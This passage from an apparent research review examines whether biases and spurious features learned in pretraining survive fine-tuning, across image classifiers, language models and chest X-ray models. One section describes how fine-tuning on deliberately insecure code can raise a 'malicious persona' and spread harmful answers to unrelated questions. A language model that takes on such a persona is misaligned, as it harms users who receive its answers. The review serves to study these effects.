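The COCO results are similar but less clear. For recognising chairs, with a correlation level of 20% and 5,000 images, MoCo had an AUC of 0.81 and a gap of −0.015. A source model pretrained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, had a better AUC of 0.84 but a larger gap of −0.024. Fine-tuning the Places model at a level of 40% kept the AUC at 0.84 and reduced the gap to −0.002. However, the gaps were already small, and they did not shrink steadily as the correlation level changed. Wang and Russakovsky searched eleven levels for a good setting, so some of the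 improvement could be luck.

They also tested a different kind of bias, in which the source model has never seen one form of an object. For example, a network pretrained only on pump dispensers of soap may do badly on bars of soap. They simulated this with pairs of facial attributes. After fine-tuning on 128 images, the AUC on an attribute was 0.124 lower for networks that had not seen it in pretraining than for networks that had. With 1,024 images, the difference was 0.036. Raising the unfamiliar form's share of the positive examples from 10% to 30% closed the difference for six of twelve pairs at 128 images and for eight at 1,024. Fine-tuning data seems able to supply missing features as well as correct unwanted ones, although not always completely at these dataset sizes.

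### The disagreement between the two image studies

These findings seem to conflict with Salman and colleagues' report that an inherited bias can persist even when the target data are de-biased. Wang and Russakovsky trained every layer, and they think the results probably differ because Salman and colleagues froze layers.

That explanation fits the results for the yellow square placed on target images at random, where only the frozen networks kept a response. It doesn't explain why Salman and colleagues also found persistence under full fine-tuning, in which every layer is trained. The table lists results for full fine-tuning, with the first five rows from Salman and colleagues and the last two from Wang and Russakovsky.

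| Feature and task | Does the feature vary in the target data? | Does it predict the label there? | Inherited effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, various tasks | No | No | Remains |
| People, dogs against cats | No | No | Remains |
| Gender, age from portraits of women | No | No | Remains |
| Yellow square placed at random | Yes | No | Disappears |
| Gender, age from portraits of men and women | Yes | No | Remains |
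| Gender, eleven attributes, 1,024 images | Yes | To varying degrees | Remains for four |
| Gender, earrings and eyebags, more images | Yes | Yes | Fades |

Variation in the feature within the target data explains these results better than layer freezing does. In the first three rows, the feature never varies, so relying on it causes no errors during fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky's target datasets all contained both men and women, so fine-tuning could correct the network's response to gender.

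The fifth row is the exception because the inherited effect remained after training on 10,000 portraits in which gender did not predict age. By contrast, Wang and Russakovsky's networks had converged by about 4,096 images, even for eyebags.

The choice of task may explain much of this. Wang and Russakovsky kept only attributes that look the same on men and women, and one example they give of an excluded attribute is "young", which Salman and colleagues classified. Cues to age overlap with cues to gender, so balanced data may not fully separate them. Salman and colleagues also used the same task for source and target, which makes it easier for an inherited feature to persist. Wang and Russakovsky searched over five learning rates and four weight decays, while Salman and colleagues used one setting.

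The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both found that an inherited response to gender can still affect an adapted model when the target data contain both men and women. A cleaner comparison would keep the feature, task and training settings the same and raise the share of target images with the feature from zero. The CelebA datasets with 0%, 20% and 50% men come close, but Salman and colleagues report only that some inherited effect remained in each.

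### Why the starting point can stop mattering

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, provide a theorem that helps explain this pattern. It concerns a linear classifier that starts from source weights *w*₀ and learns from target data by gradient descent on the logistic loss. With a suitable learning rate, it ends at

*ŵ* = *w*\* + *P w*₀,

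where *w*\* depends only on the target data, and *P* keeps the part of the source weights at right angles to every target image. The second term is the persistence already familiar from the linear example with the watermark. The first term adds that in the directions the target images do cover, the final weights are the same whatever the source model was.

Now suppose that watermarks do appear in the target images. If they are unrelated to the label, training brings the weight close to zero, whether it started at 2.0 or at −5.0. If they are correlated with the label, the weight might end at 1.5, as it would if the source model had never encountered a watermark. So after the target data overwrite an inherited response, the adapted model may still rely on the watermark, but because of the target data rather than the source model.

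The theorem also suggests why the number of target images matters, since *n* images can cover at most *n* directions. But it applies only when training runs to the end and the loss has a minimum. The loss has no minimum if a linear classifier can separate the target classes perfectly, which is usually possible when there are fewer images than dimensions. Because of these conditions, and because different features share weights in a deep network, the theorem is better as a guide to which comparisons to make than as a prediction for any real network.

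Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on vision transformers. In one experiment, they tinted ImageNet images so that the tint was correlated with the class in the fine-tuning images but not in the test images. In another, only the test images were tinted. They compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on ordinary images. Pretraining helped substantially with unfamiliar tints, but hardly at all when the tint was a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. Changing the strength of the correlation made little difference. So starting from a model without an unwanted feature does little to prevent it from learning that feature from the target data.

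The source models had no planted biases, so this is only indirect evidence about inheritance. It still supports the prediction that the source model matters mainly for inputs unlike those in the target data.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to recognise blond hair using only 64 images. In CelebA, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men, so a classifier can easily come to rely on gender. The researchers took 32 portraits of women and edited a copy of each to have the other hair colour, so that only hair colour predicted the label. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of gender and hair colour the model handles worst. Relative to its overall accuracy, the model fine-tuned on these 64 images had higher worst-group accuracy than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA.

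This worked even though the target data contained no portraits of men. Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned on women only, but their networks continued to associate men with old age. Both results are consistent with the theorem because, with no men in the target data, the networks' response to men depended largely on the source model. Salman and colleagues' source model had learned a strong association between men and age, whereas CLIP apparently had no comparable association between men and hair colour that carried over to this task. A developer who uses this kind of target dataset therefore depends heavily on having a good source model.

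### Gender associations in existing source models

In most of these experiments, researchers had deliberately strengthened a bias in the source model. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023), Ranjit, Ray and colleagues instead fine-tuned six commonly downloaded models on COCO and on the much larger Open Images dataset.

Their main measure, the Bias Transfer Score, compares internal activations. For each pair of image sets, such as "car" and "car with a man", they calculated the average similarity between the two sets' activations, once before fine-tuning and once after. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities. It is 1 if fine-tuning leaves the order of the pairs unchanged and close to 0 if the old and new orders are unrelated.

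The same study also tested whether a model represents surfboards as closer to men, and fashion items as closer to women, than the reverse. A positive value means it does. The last two columns give this value before and after fine-tuning on Open Images.

| Source model | Transfer score, COCO | Transfer score, Open Images | Surfboard test, before | Surfboard test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
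| ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| BiT (ResNet-50, full ImageNet) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| CLIP | 0.87 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| SimCLR | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.15 | −0.27 |
| MoCo | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 | −0.12 |

Ranjit and colleagues conclude that models keep more of their earlier associations when the target dataset is smaller. The transfer scores fit this for five of the six models. But the researchers used different test images for the two datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The reported *p*-values also imply that each COCO score comes from only nine pairs and each Open Images score from only twelve, so many of the differences between scores could be noise.

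A high transfer score isn't necessarily a sign of bias either. Two networks with no shared history might rank the pairs similarly just because some of the images look more alike than others. A network trained from scratch on the target data would have provided a baseline.

The surfboard test is stronger evidence of inheritance because all six models learned from the same target data but ended with different association values. BiT and CLIP, which had the most pretraining data and the strongest initial associations, still had clearly positive values after fine-tuning, while the other four ended slightly below zero. A similar test with cars instead of surfboards gave a less clear result. All six models had positive values after fine-tuning, and four had larger values than before. In those four, the target data may have introduced or strengthened the association.

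Ranjit and colleagues also suggest that models trained without labels pass on less bias. The evidence for this is thin because, as they acknowledge, the pattern holds for MoCo but not SimCLR. They also measured only which associations are present in the activations, not whether the adapted models use those associations to make predictions.

*From Global to Local* did measure adapted performance, and found that bias before adaptation did not predict bias afterwards. It tested ten CLIP models of similar accuracy, all adapted with the same data and settings. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

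### Retraining only the last layer

Balanced target data can sometimes correct a network even when most of its layers are frozen. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks normally on biased datasets, then replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a smaller dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. They call this method Deep Feature Reweighting.

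One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. A network trained on them had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. A network trained only on images with matching backgrounds still scored 94% on grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on the original test images. Both networks had clearly learned to recognise the birds, but gave the background too much weight.

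Accuracies in percent before and after the researchers retrained the last layer were:

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair in CelebA | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
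| Toxic comments | Mentions of social groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The gains for the worst groups are large, but average accuracy fell in every task, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. The method also needs data with known groups, so the developer has to know which cue is misleading.

A new last layer can help only if the frozen features contain enough information about the real object, in a form that the layer can separate from the misleading cue. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this failed when they joined a simple handwritten digit to a harder picture of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle during training. The features then held too little usable information about the vehicle for a new last layer to work well. A new last layer could recover the vehicle when the digit matched it 95% or 99% of the time, and could recover easier objects, such as clothes, even when the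 digit always matched.

This helps to explain why frozen features worked well here but not for Salman and colleagues' yellow square. For the four tasks above, Kirichenko and colleagues had already trained every layer on the target task, so the features suited it well. Salman and colleagues had only ImageNet features, which may not have separated the square as cleanly.

Kirichenko and colleagues' own ImageNet results are closer to ordinary transfer and less impressive. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape. On images where the two conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. The new last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%.

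Pretraining and last-layer retraining can still complement each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied both to satellite images, with test images from later years than the training images and some regions rare in the training data. Each method improved accuracy on the worst region, and the two mostly corrected different images. Combining them worked best and kept most of the corrections from each.

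Balanced data had more mixed results in later tests. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that retraining only the last layer on medical data can raise accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. In *SWiFT* (2025), full fine-tuning on reweighted, balanced data gave inconsistent results for models that had already learned a strong spurious correlation. Retraining only the last layer generally gave a higher AUC and less bias, although the AUC was poor in some cases. These models had learned the bias along with the task, which probably makes it harder to remove than the bias in Wang and Russakovsky's general-purpose source models.

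Target data can also overwrite good features with bad ones. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) describes a method that pretrains a classifier on synthetic images with equal numbers from each group, then adapts it to biased real images. The researchers trained only the last layer in the second step because full fine-tuning could have brought the bias back. In Muhumuza and Kalenzi's chest X-ray experiment, the target data may likewise have rewarded an unwanted response. After full fine-tuning, the attention head still favoured the corner with printed text on 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before.

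## Does the same happen in language models?

Language models can also respond to words that predict an answer without bearing on it. For example, a model may infer a person's nationality from their name, or label a comment abusive because it contains the word "gay". Phrasing can also mislead a model, which may favour a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate over one described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

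Studies of whether fine-tuned language models inherit such responses have reached opposing conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

### Evidence that the fine-tuning data matter more

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on two tasks. One was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to flag toxic comments, using just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. For each occupation they calculated

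ratio = TPR(she/her) / TPR(he/him),

where TPR is the share of people in that occupation whom the model classifies correctly. For comments, they measured how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention each of 50 identity terms.

They then altered the pretrained model by adding noise to its word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word), removing directions associated with gender, or skipping pretraining altogether. The biases after fine-tuning hardly changed. However strongly they removed the gender directions, the model still recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often when the biography had used he/him. Networks with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations as the pretrained model (a correlation of 0.93), though the correlation for identity terms was lower, at 0.64. These correlations compare the pattern of biases, not their size,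 and skipping pretraining did modestly reduce the median bias against identity terms.

A regression supported this finding. When the share of she/her biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio was 6.5% higher. A change in the pretrained model's gender association as large as mitigation achieved for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in the ratio. The pretrained model mattered more for comments. When its sentiment towards a term was one standard deviation more negative, the false positive rate was 3.7% higher, compared with 6.3% higher for a 10% increase in toxic mentions.

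The regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pretrained model's gaps barely changed when Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation in the data. The share of she/her biographies is therefore probably a proxy for something else, such as how biographies describe women and men in the same job.

Their study is better known for evidence against inheritance, but one of its experiments is good evidence for it. The experiment closely resembles fine-tuning on images without watermarks. They deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model still had almost the same pattern of false alarms as before (a correlation of 0.93), while the pattern in networks without pretraining no longer resembled the original (0.09). Without examples of the terms in the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model's output apparently depended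 on how people use those terms on the web.

Another result fits less well. When the researchers deleted only the toxic comments that mentioned the terms, the pretrained model's pattern again stayed the same (0.99). The remaining comments that mentioned the terms were all non-toxic, so one would expect training on them to weaken the association with toxicity.

### Evidence that upstream mitigation carries over

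Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, inserted an extra stage between pretraining and the final task. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing its reliance on group terms, then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset with no mitigation. The first stage minimised

loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of (change in prediction when a group term is removed)²,

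where α sets the strength of the penalty.

The table gives the results for detecting hate speech on Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Each number is the sum of how far each group term's false positive rate is from the overall rate on 77,000 template sentences, so lower is better.

| Final dataset and earlier stage | No earlier stage | Earlier stage, no mitigation | Earlier stage, mitigated | Mitigation in the final stage |
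|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, after other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab, after Stormfront | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront, after Gab | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle columns, because both models were first trained on the same data. Mitigation carried over clearly when both stages used Gab posts. When the stages used different datasets, mitigation lowered the score by only 1.8 and 1.4, which is within the variation between runs. Much of the improvement over having no earlier stage came from the extra training itself.

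In a different task, flagging toxic tweets, mitigation in an earlier stage raised accuracy on tweets in African American English from 79.0% to 81.2%. Applying the same method in the final stage did not help. But when mitigation targeted two kinds of bias at once, one combination left the final Gab model worse on the template sentences than it was with no mitigation in the earlier stage (21.3 against 12.4).

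Freezing the mitigated layers did not reliably preserve the benefit. It lowered the bias score on Gab from 12.2 to 7.8 but raised it on Stormfront from 6.9 to 8.2, and accuracy on the tweets fell to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task, so its last layer relies on simple spurious cues.

These results conflict with those of Steed and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. Jin and colleagues changed how the model used group terms in a task close to the final one, while Steed and colleagues changed associations in the word embeddings, which a classifier does not have to use. Steed and colleagues regard the earlier study by Jin and colleagues as consistent with theirs, since its mitigation was a form of fine-tuning.

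### Names and nationalities in summaries

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, studied generated text instead of classification. They took Wikipedia biographies that state a person's nationality, replaced the name with one from another country, and used two fine-tuned models, BART and PEGASUS, to summarize the altered text. When they renamed the French sprinter Antoine Richard as Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that he was born in Tokyo, although the text still described an athlete from France.

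BART gave the nationality suggested by the new name in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. Names from outside Wikipedia produced a similar pattern, so the model was probably not just repeating memorized biographies.

To trace the errors to pretraining, the researchers gave the pretrained models the unfinished sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" and checked whether the right country scored highest. The better a pretrained model guessed a country, the more often its fine-tuned version tended to insert that country wrongly. The rank correlation was about 0.8 for both models, although PEGASUS made far fewer errors because it mostly copied phrases from the article. BART models fine-tuned on two cleaner news datasets also made fewer errors, but the correlation was higher, at 0.91 and 0.94.

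The method of adaptation mattered too. The adapters here, like LoRA's, are small additions to a frozen model. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a wrong nationality:

| Method | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.8 | 13.1 | 27.1 | 3.7 | 12.9 |
| Adapter | 2.1 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Last decoder layer only | 0.7 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

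Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the distribution of errors across regions stays essentially the same. Asian names remain the worst affected, but the ratio of their error rate to the European rate rises from about two with full fine-tuning to nearly four with last-layer training.

In the yellow square experiments, freezing the network made an inherited response persist more strongly, whereas here training fewer weights reduced the errors. The fine-tuning data may explain the difference. These results come from the news dataset XSum, and models trained on it are known to add facts that are not in the article. Full fine-tuning may teach this behavior more thoroughly, and the added facts often come from pretraining. Last-layer training also made the model copy more, which gives it fewer chances to add facts.

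This bias directly causes factual errors, which are stronger evidence of harm than a shift in internal associations. But the error rates were measured using deliberately mismatched names. In ordinary use, the bias would mainly affect people whose names suggest a country other than their own, such as the children of immigrants.

### Swapping the instruction data

The models in these studies are small and old by current standards, and developers now usually adapt language models differently, by fine-tuning them on instructions with example answers or by describing the task in a prompt. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* (2024) describes the earlier fine-tuning studies as finding limited effects of the pretrained model on fairness, and reports a contrasting result for prompting, which is unsurprising because a prompt doesn't change the model's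 weights.

Instruction tuning is a harder test of whether such features persist. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*) measured 32 cognitive biases, some of which are responses to irrelevant wording. To test for anchoring, for example, they ask a model how much a manager should allocate to some purpose, with or without first asking whether the amount should be more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two average answers, scaled to between −1 and 1.

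They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the instruction datasets that developers had originally used for them, Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds. If biases come from the instructions, the OLMo and T5 models trained on Tulu-2 should have similar biases, whereas biases from pretraining should make the two versions of OLMo similar.

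To compare these possibilities, the researchers listed each model's 32 scores as a vector and grouped the vectors in different ways. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For one model it is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is its average distance to models in its own group and *b* its average distance to the other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and 0 means no separation.

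| Grouping | Average silhouette | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

The pretrained model clearly predicts the biases better than the instruction data do. But a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with the same pretraining are only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest. These results support a larger role for pretraining, but they are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that biases originate primarily there. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so grouping by pretrained model doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data.

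All of these runs used LoRA, which might increase the pretrained model's influence because it leaves the original weights frozen. But the same pattern appeared in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B that other developers released, so LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The scores before instruction tuning complicate the idea that models inherit their biases from pretraining. One measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, was close to zero in both pretrained models (0.04 in OLMo and −0.03 in T5). After their original fine-tuning, it was −0.32 in OLMo and 0.50 in T5. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 still had positive ones.

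Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a latent bias that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out. If so, testing the source model's behaviour would not have revealed the problem. Alternatively, the pretrained models may not have followed the questions well enough to show any consistent preference.

### Associations between events

A language model can also answer a logic question from what it knows about the subject instead of from the stated premises. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) tested this with PrOntoQA, a set of yes-or-no logic problems. They compared ordinary problems with versions whose terms were swapped to contradict common sense and versions with invented words. GPT-4o scored 85.0% on the ordinary problems, 67.0% on the swapped ones and 78.3% on those with invented words. Asking it to reason step by step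 raised its score on the swapped problems to 80.3%.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, on ordinary problems. For comparison, they had another model replace each event in the text with a random capital letter, both in training and in testing. Accuracies in percent, for models trained to give only the answer, were:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Swapped | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
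| 100 problems | 99.8 | 61.5 | 71.3 |
| 90% of the dataset | 100.0 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| 100 problems, events as letters | 89.0 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| 90% of the dataset, events as letters | 99.3 | 91.5 | 95.5 |

Fine-tuning on more ordinary data did not improve accuracy on swapped problems, where guessing would score 50%. Common sense gives the right answer throughout the ordinary data, so training on that data never penalises a model for relying on it. The failure may therefore come partly from the fine-tuning data and partly from pretraining. GPT-4o's lower score on the swapped problems is better evidence that pretraining contributes, since Gui and Ji did not fine-tune it on this task.

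Replacing events with letters improved accuracy on swapped problems by more than 20 points, even with 100 examples. This hides the misleading words from the model, so the association may still be present in the weights. The benefit also depends on the task. On a second dataset of causal questions, GPT-4o without step-by-step reasoning scored about 56% on all three versions, which is too close to chance to infer much about its use of common sense.

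### When fine-tuning strengthens an existing association

Fine-tuning can also make an existing tendency stronger if the new examples share it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a language model's answer as a mixture over personas, such as a teacher or a malicious programmer:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt).

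Suppose a model gives the malicious persona a probability of 2% on an ordinary question, and that this persona answers harmfully half the time while the others never do. The model then answers harmfully 1% of the time. If fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code raises the persona's probability to 20% on every prompt, the rate rises to 10%, even on questions unrelated to code. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, the same insecure code did not have this broad effect when the examples presented it as educational.

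The paper tests a similar effect with political slant. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, of which 70% leaned right and the rest were neutral. On subjects such as immigration and gun control, the probability of a right-leaning response rose from 0.336 to 0.473. When they blocked the main direction of change in each adapted weight matrix during fine-tuning, the probability rose only to 0.397.

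The posts were about finance, so the change on other subjects suggests that the pretrained model already connected these opinions. But the model could have learned part of the slant from the new data, so the change doesn't prove that fine-tuning strengthened a single existing factor. Comparing this model with one fine-tuned only on the neutral posts would also show how much of the shift comes from Reddit's casual style.

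### Why the results differ from those for images

Dataset size explains only part of the difference. Steed and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of examples, while some of the image experiments that found persistence used about 1,000. But Itzhak and colleagues trained on roughly 350,000 instructions and still found that the pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data.

Whether fine-tuning removes a bias also depends on the kind of bias. An occupation classifier is trained with a correct label for every biography, so training can correct the errors it makes by relying on a misleading word. Instruction data rarely contain the same question with and without an irrelevant anchor, and news summaries rarely pair a Japanese name with French nationality. Even a large fine-tuning dataset therefore does little to directly correct the biases that Itzhak and colleagues and Ladhak and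 colleagues measured.

This is close to the condition that mattered for images, where an inherited response was more likely to persist if the feature never varied in the target data. Deleting the identity terms tests this most directly in text.

Text also differs from images in how much the pretraining and fine-tuning data overlap. Web pages and online biographies reflect the same stereotypes about nurses and surgeons, so a model can learn them during fine-tuning even if it didn't learn them in pretraining. This may be why Steed and colleagues found such similar gaps with and without pretraining. A Chinese watermark that appears on web photographs but never on a hospital's X-rays is different, because a model could learn to respond to it only in pretraining. The main result from Steed and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning would remove that response.

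## Do pretraining features survive fine-tuning on medical images?

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) found a neuron that detects Chinese characters in a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network common in medical imaging, that had been fine-tuned on CheXpert. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays from a Californian hospital. Chinese characters are unlikely to appear in it, so the neuron's response almost certainly comes from pretraining.

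### Neuron 768

DORA is a method for finding neurons that respond to unusual patterns compared with the rest of their layer. In DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, it identified neuron 768, one of 1,024 in the last layer below the class scores. Images generated to activate this neuron as strongly as possible contained shapes like Chinese characters.

They then trained every layer on CheXpert's 224,316 training images until the network converged. The network learned the task well, reaching an AUC of 0.88 on the validation X-rays. Neuron 768 was still an outlier in its layer, and the images generated for it still resembled Chinese writing. The neuron still responded more strongly to photographs with Chinese text than to the same photographs without the text.

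The paper shows this last result for neuron 768 as a graph and describes its AUC as still high. For neuron 427, which detects Latin text, it gives exact AUCs of 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.81 after. An earlier version of the paper reported on another Latin-text neuron, 885, whose AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.81. That version suggested that fine-tuning might have reinforced the response, because X-rays often have a small R or L to mark the patient's right or left side. But the two neurons' AUCs moved in opposite directions, and the researchers did not repeat the fine-tuning to see how much such numbers vary, so the evidence that the responses survive fine-tuning is much better than the evidence that fine-tuning reinforces them.

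CheXpert has about 110 times as many training images as the flower dataset in Salman and colleagues' experiments. The result suggests that a detector can survive fine-tuning even on a very large dataset if none of the images contradict it.

The test images were ImageNet photographs with added characters, so the experiment is evidence that the detector is present in the adapted network. It doesn't establish that any diagnosis depends on it. DenseNet-121 computes the score for a disease *d* from the average activations *aₖ* of the 1,024 neurons:

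score(*d*) = *b*(*d*) + Σₖ *wₖ*(*d*) *aₖ*.

Adding Chinese characters to an X-ray changes this score by *w*₇₆₈(*d*) × (change in *a*₇₆₈), plus any effect through the other 1,023 neurons. If the characters raise the activation by 0.5 and the weight is 0.02, the score rises by 0.01, and a probability of 50% becomes 50.25%. If the weight is 2, the score rises by 1, and the probability becomes 73%.

Bykov and colleagues reported neither the weight nor the change in activation on X-rays. The weight is probably large only if the neuron also responds to something useful on X-rays, such as the edges of ribs. Overlaying Chinese characters on the X-rays and measuring the change in each disease score would settle the question.

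### The attention head that favours corners

The attention head that Muhumuza and Kalenzi followed in 2026 is a similar case in a newer architecture, the vision transformer. In one of their two fine-tuning methods, they trained only the last two layers and the classifier, and the head still favoured the corner on 122 of the 123 X-rays where it had done so before fine-tuning.

That result is not evidence of persistence, because everything that determines the head's attention was frozen. The head is in the eighth of twelve layers, and its attention should have stayed the same on all 123 images. The one exception probably comes from a small difference in how the software processed the images.

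After full fine-tuning, the head still favoured the corner on 121 of those images and began to do so on four others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour, but gaining four images and losing two could easily be chance. A more sensitive measure, the average ratio of attention on the corner to attention on the centre, fell 18%, from 35.6 to 29.2 (*p* = 0.009), which suggests that fine-tuning weakened the behaviour.

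The training settings also made persistence more likely. The learning rate was 0.00002 at the top of the network and fell by 15% with each layer down, so the head's layer trained at about half that rate. In the box experiments by Lubana and colleagues, low learning rates generally left the old response in place.

The head may be responding to isolated contrast far from the centre, which printed text often creates on X-rays, rather than to the text itself. It favoured corners with high local contrast. Its attention to the corner rose when the researchers covered the text with a flat grey patch, but fell in 158 of 200 images when they filled the area with realistic tissue texture instead.

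As with neuron 768, this is evidence that the feature is present. Switching the head off, which tests whether the model uses the feature, had no specific effect on images where the head favours the corner. In a second public X-ray classifier, switching it off changed only one diagnosis in 200.

### Explanation maps

Researchers often look for shortcuts by mapping which regions of an image contributed to a prediction. Many of these maps start from the model's output, so they come closer than attention maps to showing which regions the model uses. But a change in a map is hard to interpret.

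*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measured how concentrated saliency maps were on the chest, with 1 meaning an even spread. For DenseNet-121, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and wrong findings. A map concentrated on the chest is therefore little assurance that the finding is correct.

The maps also changed between hospitals. On CheXpert's X-rays, DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings. The average over all findings barely changed, because the hospitals had different mixes of disease. A vision transformer's maps became more concentrated at a new hospital for some findings and less concentrated for others. The study concludes that a shift in the maps alone does not show whether the model's decisions have become less reliable.

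Maps and accuracy can also change independently. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) compared methods that adjust a trained model to new, unlabelled images of tissue. Three of them illustrate the range, averaged over five architectures and two datasets:

| Method | Stability of explanations (1 = unchanged) | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| T3A | 1.000 | −0.134 |
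| ViDA | 0.928 | 0.000 |
| BN-Adapt | 0.786 | −0.016 |

T3A, which adjusts only the last layer, made the model much less accurate without changing the maps. ViDA changed the maps but not the AUC. BN-Adapt, which recalculates the batch normalisation statistics on the new images, changed the maps more than ViDA did.

Neither study followed a feature from pretraining through fine-tuning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why this is difficult in *What Fine-Tuning Changes*, a study of foundation models for prostate imaging. These models' internal activations have no explicit meaning, so it is hard to describe how adaptation has changed them.

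### ImageNet against RadImageNet

If ImageNet pretraining leaves unwanted features in medical models, pretraining on medical images might avoid them. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared ImageNet with RadImageNet, a collection of about a million CT, MR and ultrasound images in 165 classes. They trained convolutional networks to detect lung masses or collapsed lung tissue, starting from ImageNet, RadImageNet or random weights.

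They then gave the networks a chance to learn a shortcut. In the fine-tuning data, they added an artefact to a share of the images with disease, from none to all. In the test data, they added it to every image without disease, so a network that relied on it would get the answers backwards. The artefacts were a printed tag near the upper left corner, smoothing of the kind scanner software applies to reduce noise, and added noise. The smoothing and the noise were too faint to see. In a fourth version, they chose the patients so that being female was correlated with disease.

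The two sources gave similar accuracy on test images with the same correlation as the training images, but different results when the correlation was reversed. The table gives the AUC on reversed CT scans, first for networks fine-tuned without the artefact and then for networks fine-tuned with it on every scan with disease. The last column is an estimate explained below.

| Artefact | Source | AUC, artefact never in fine-tuning data | AUC, artefact on all scans with disease | Estimated learned shift |
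|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.02 | 4.3 |
| Tag | RadImageNet | 0.84 | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.01 | 4.0 |
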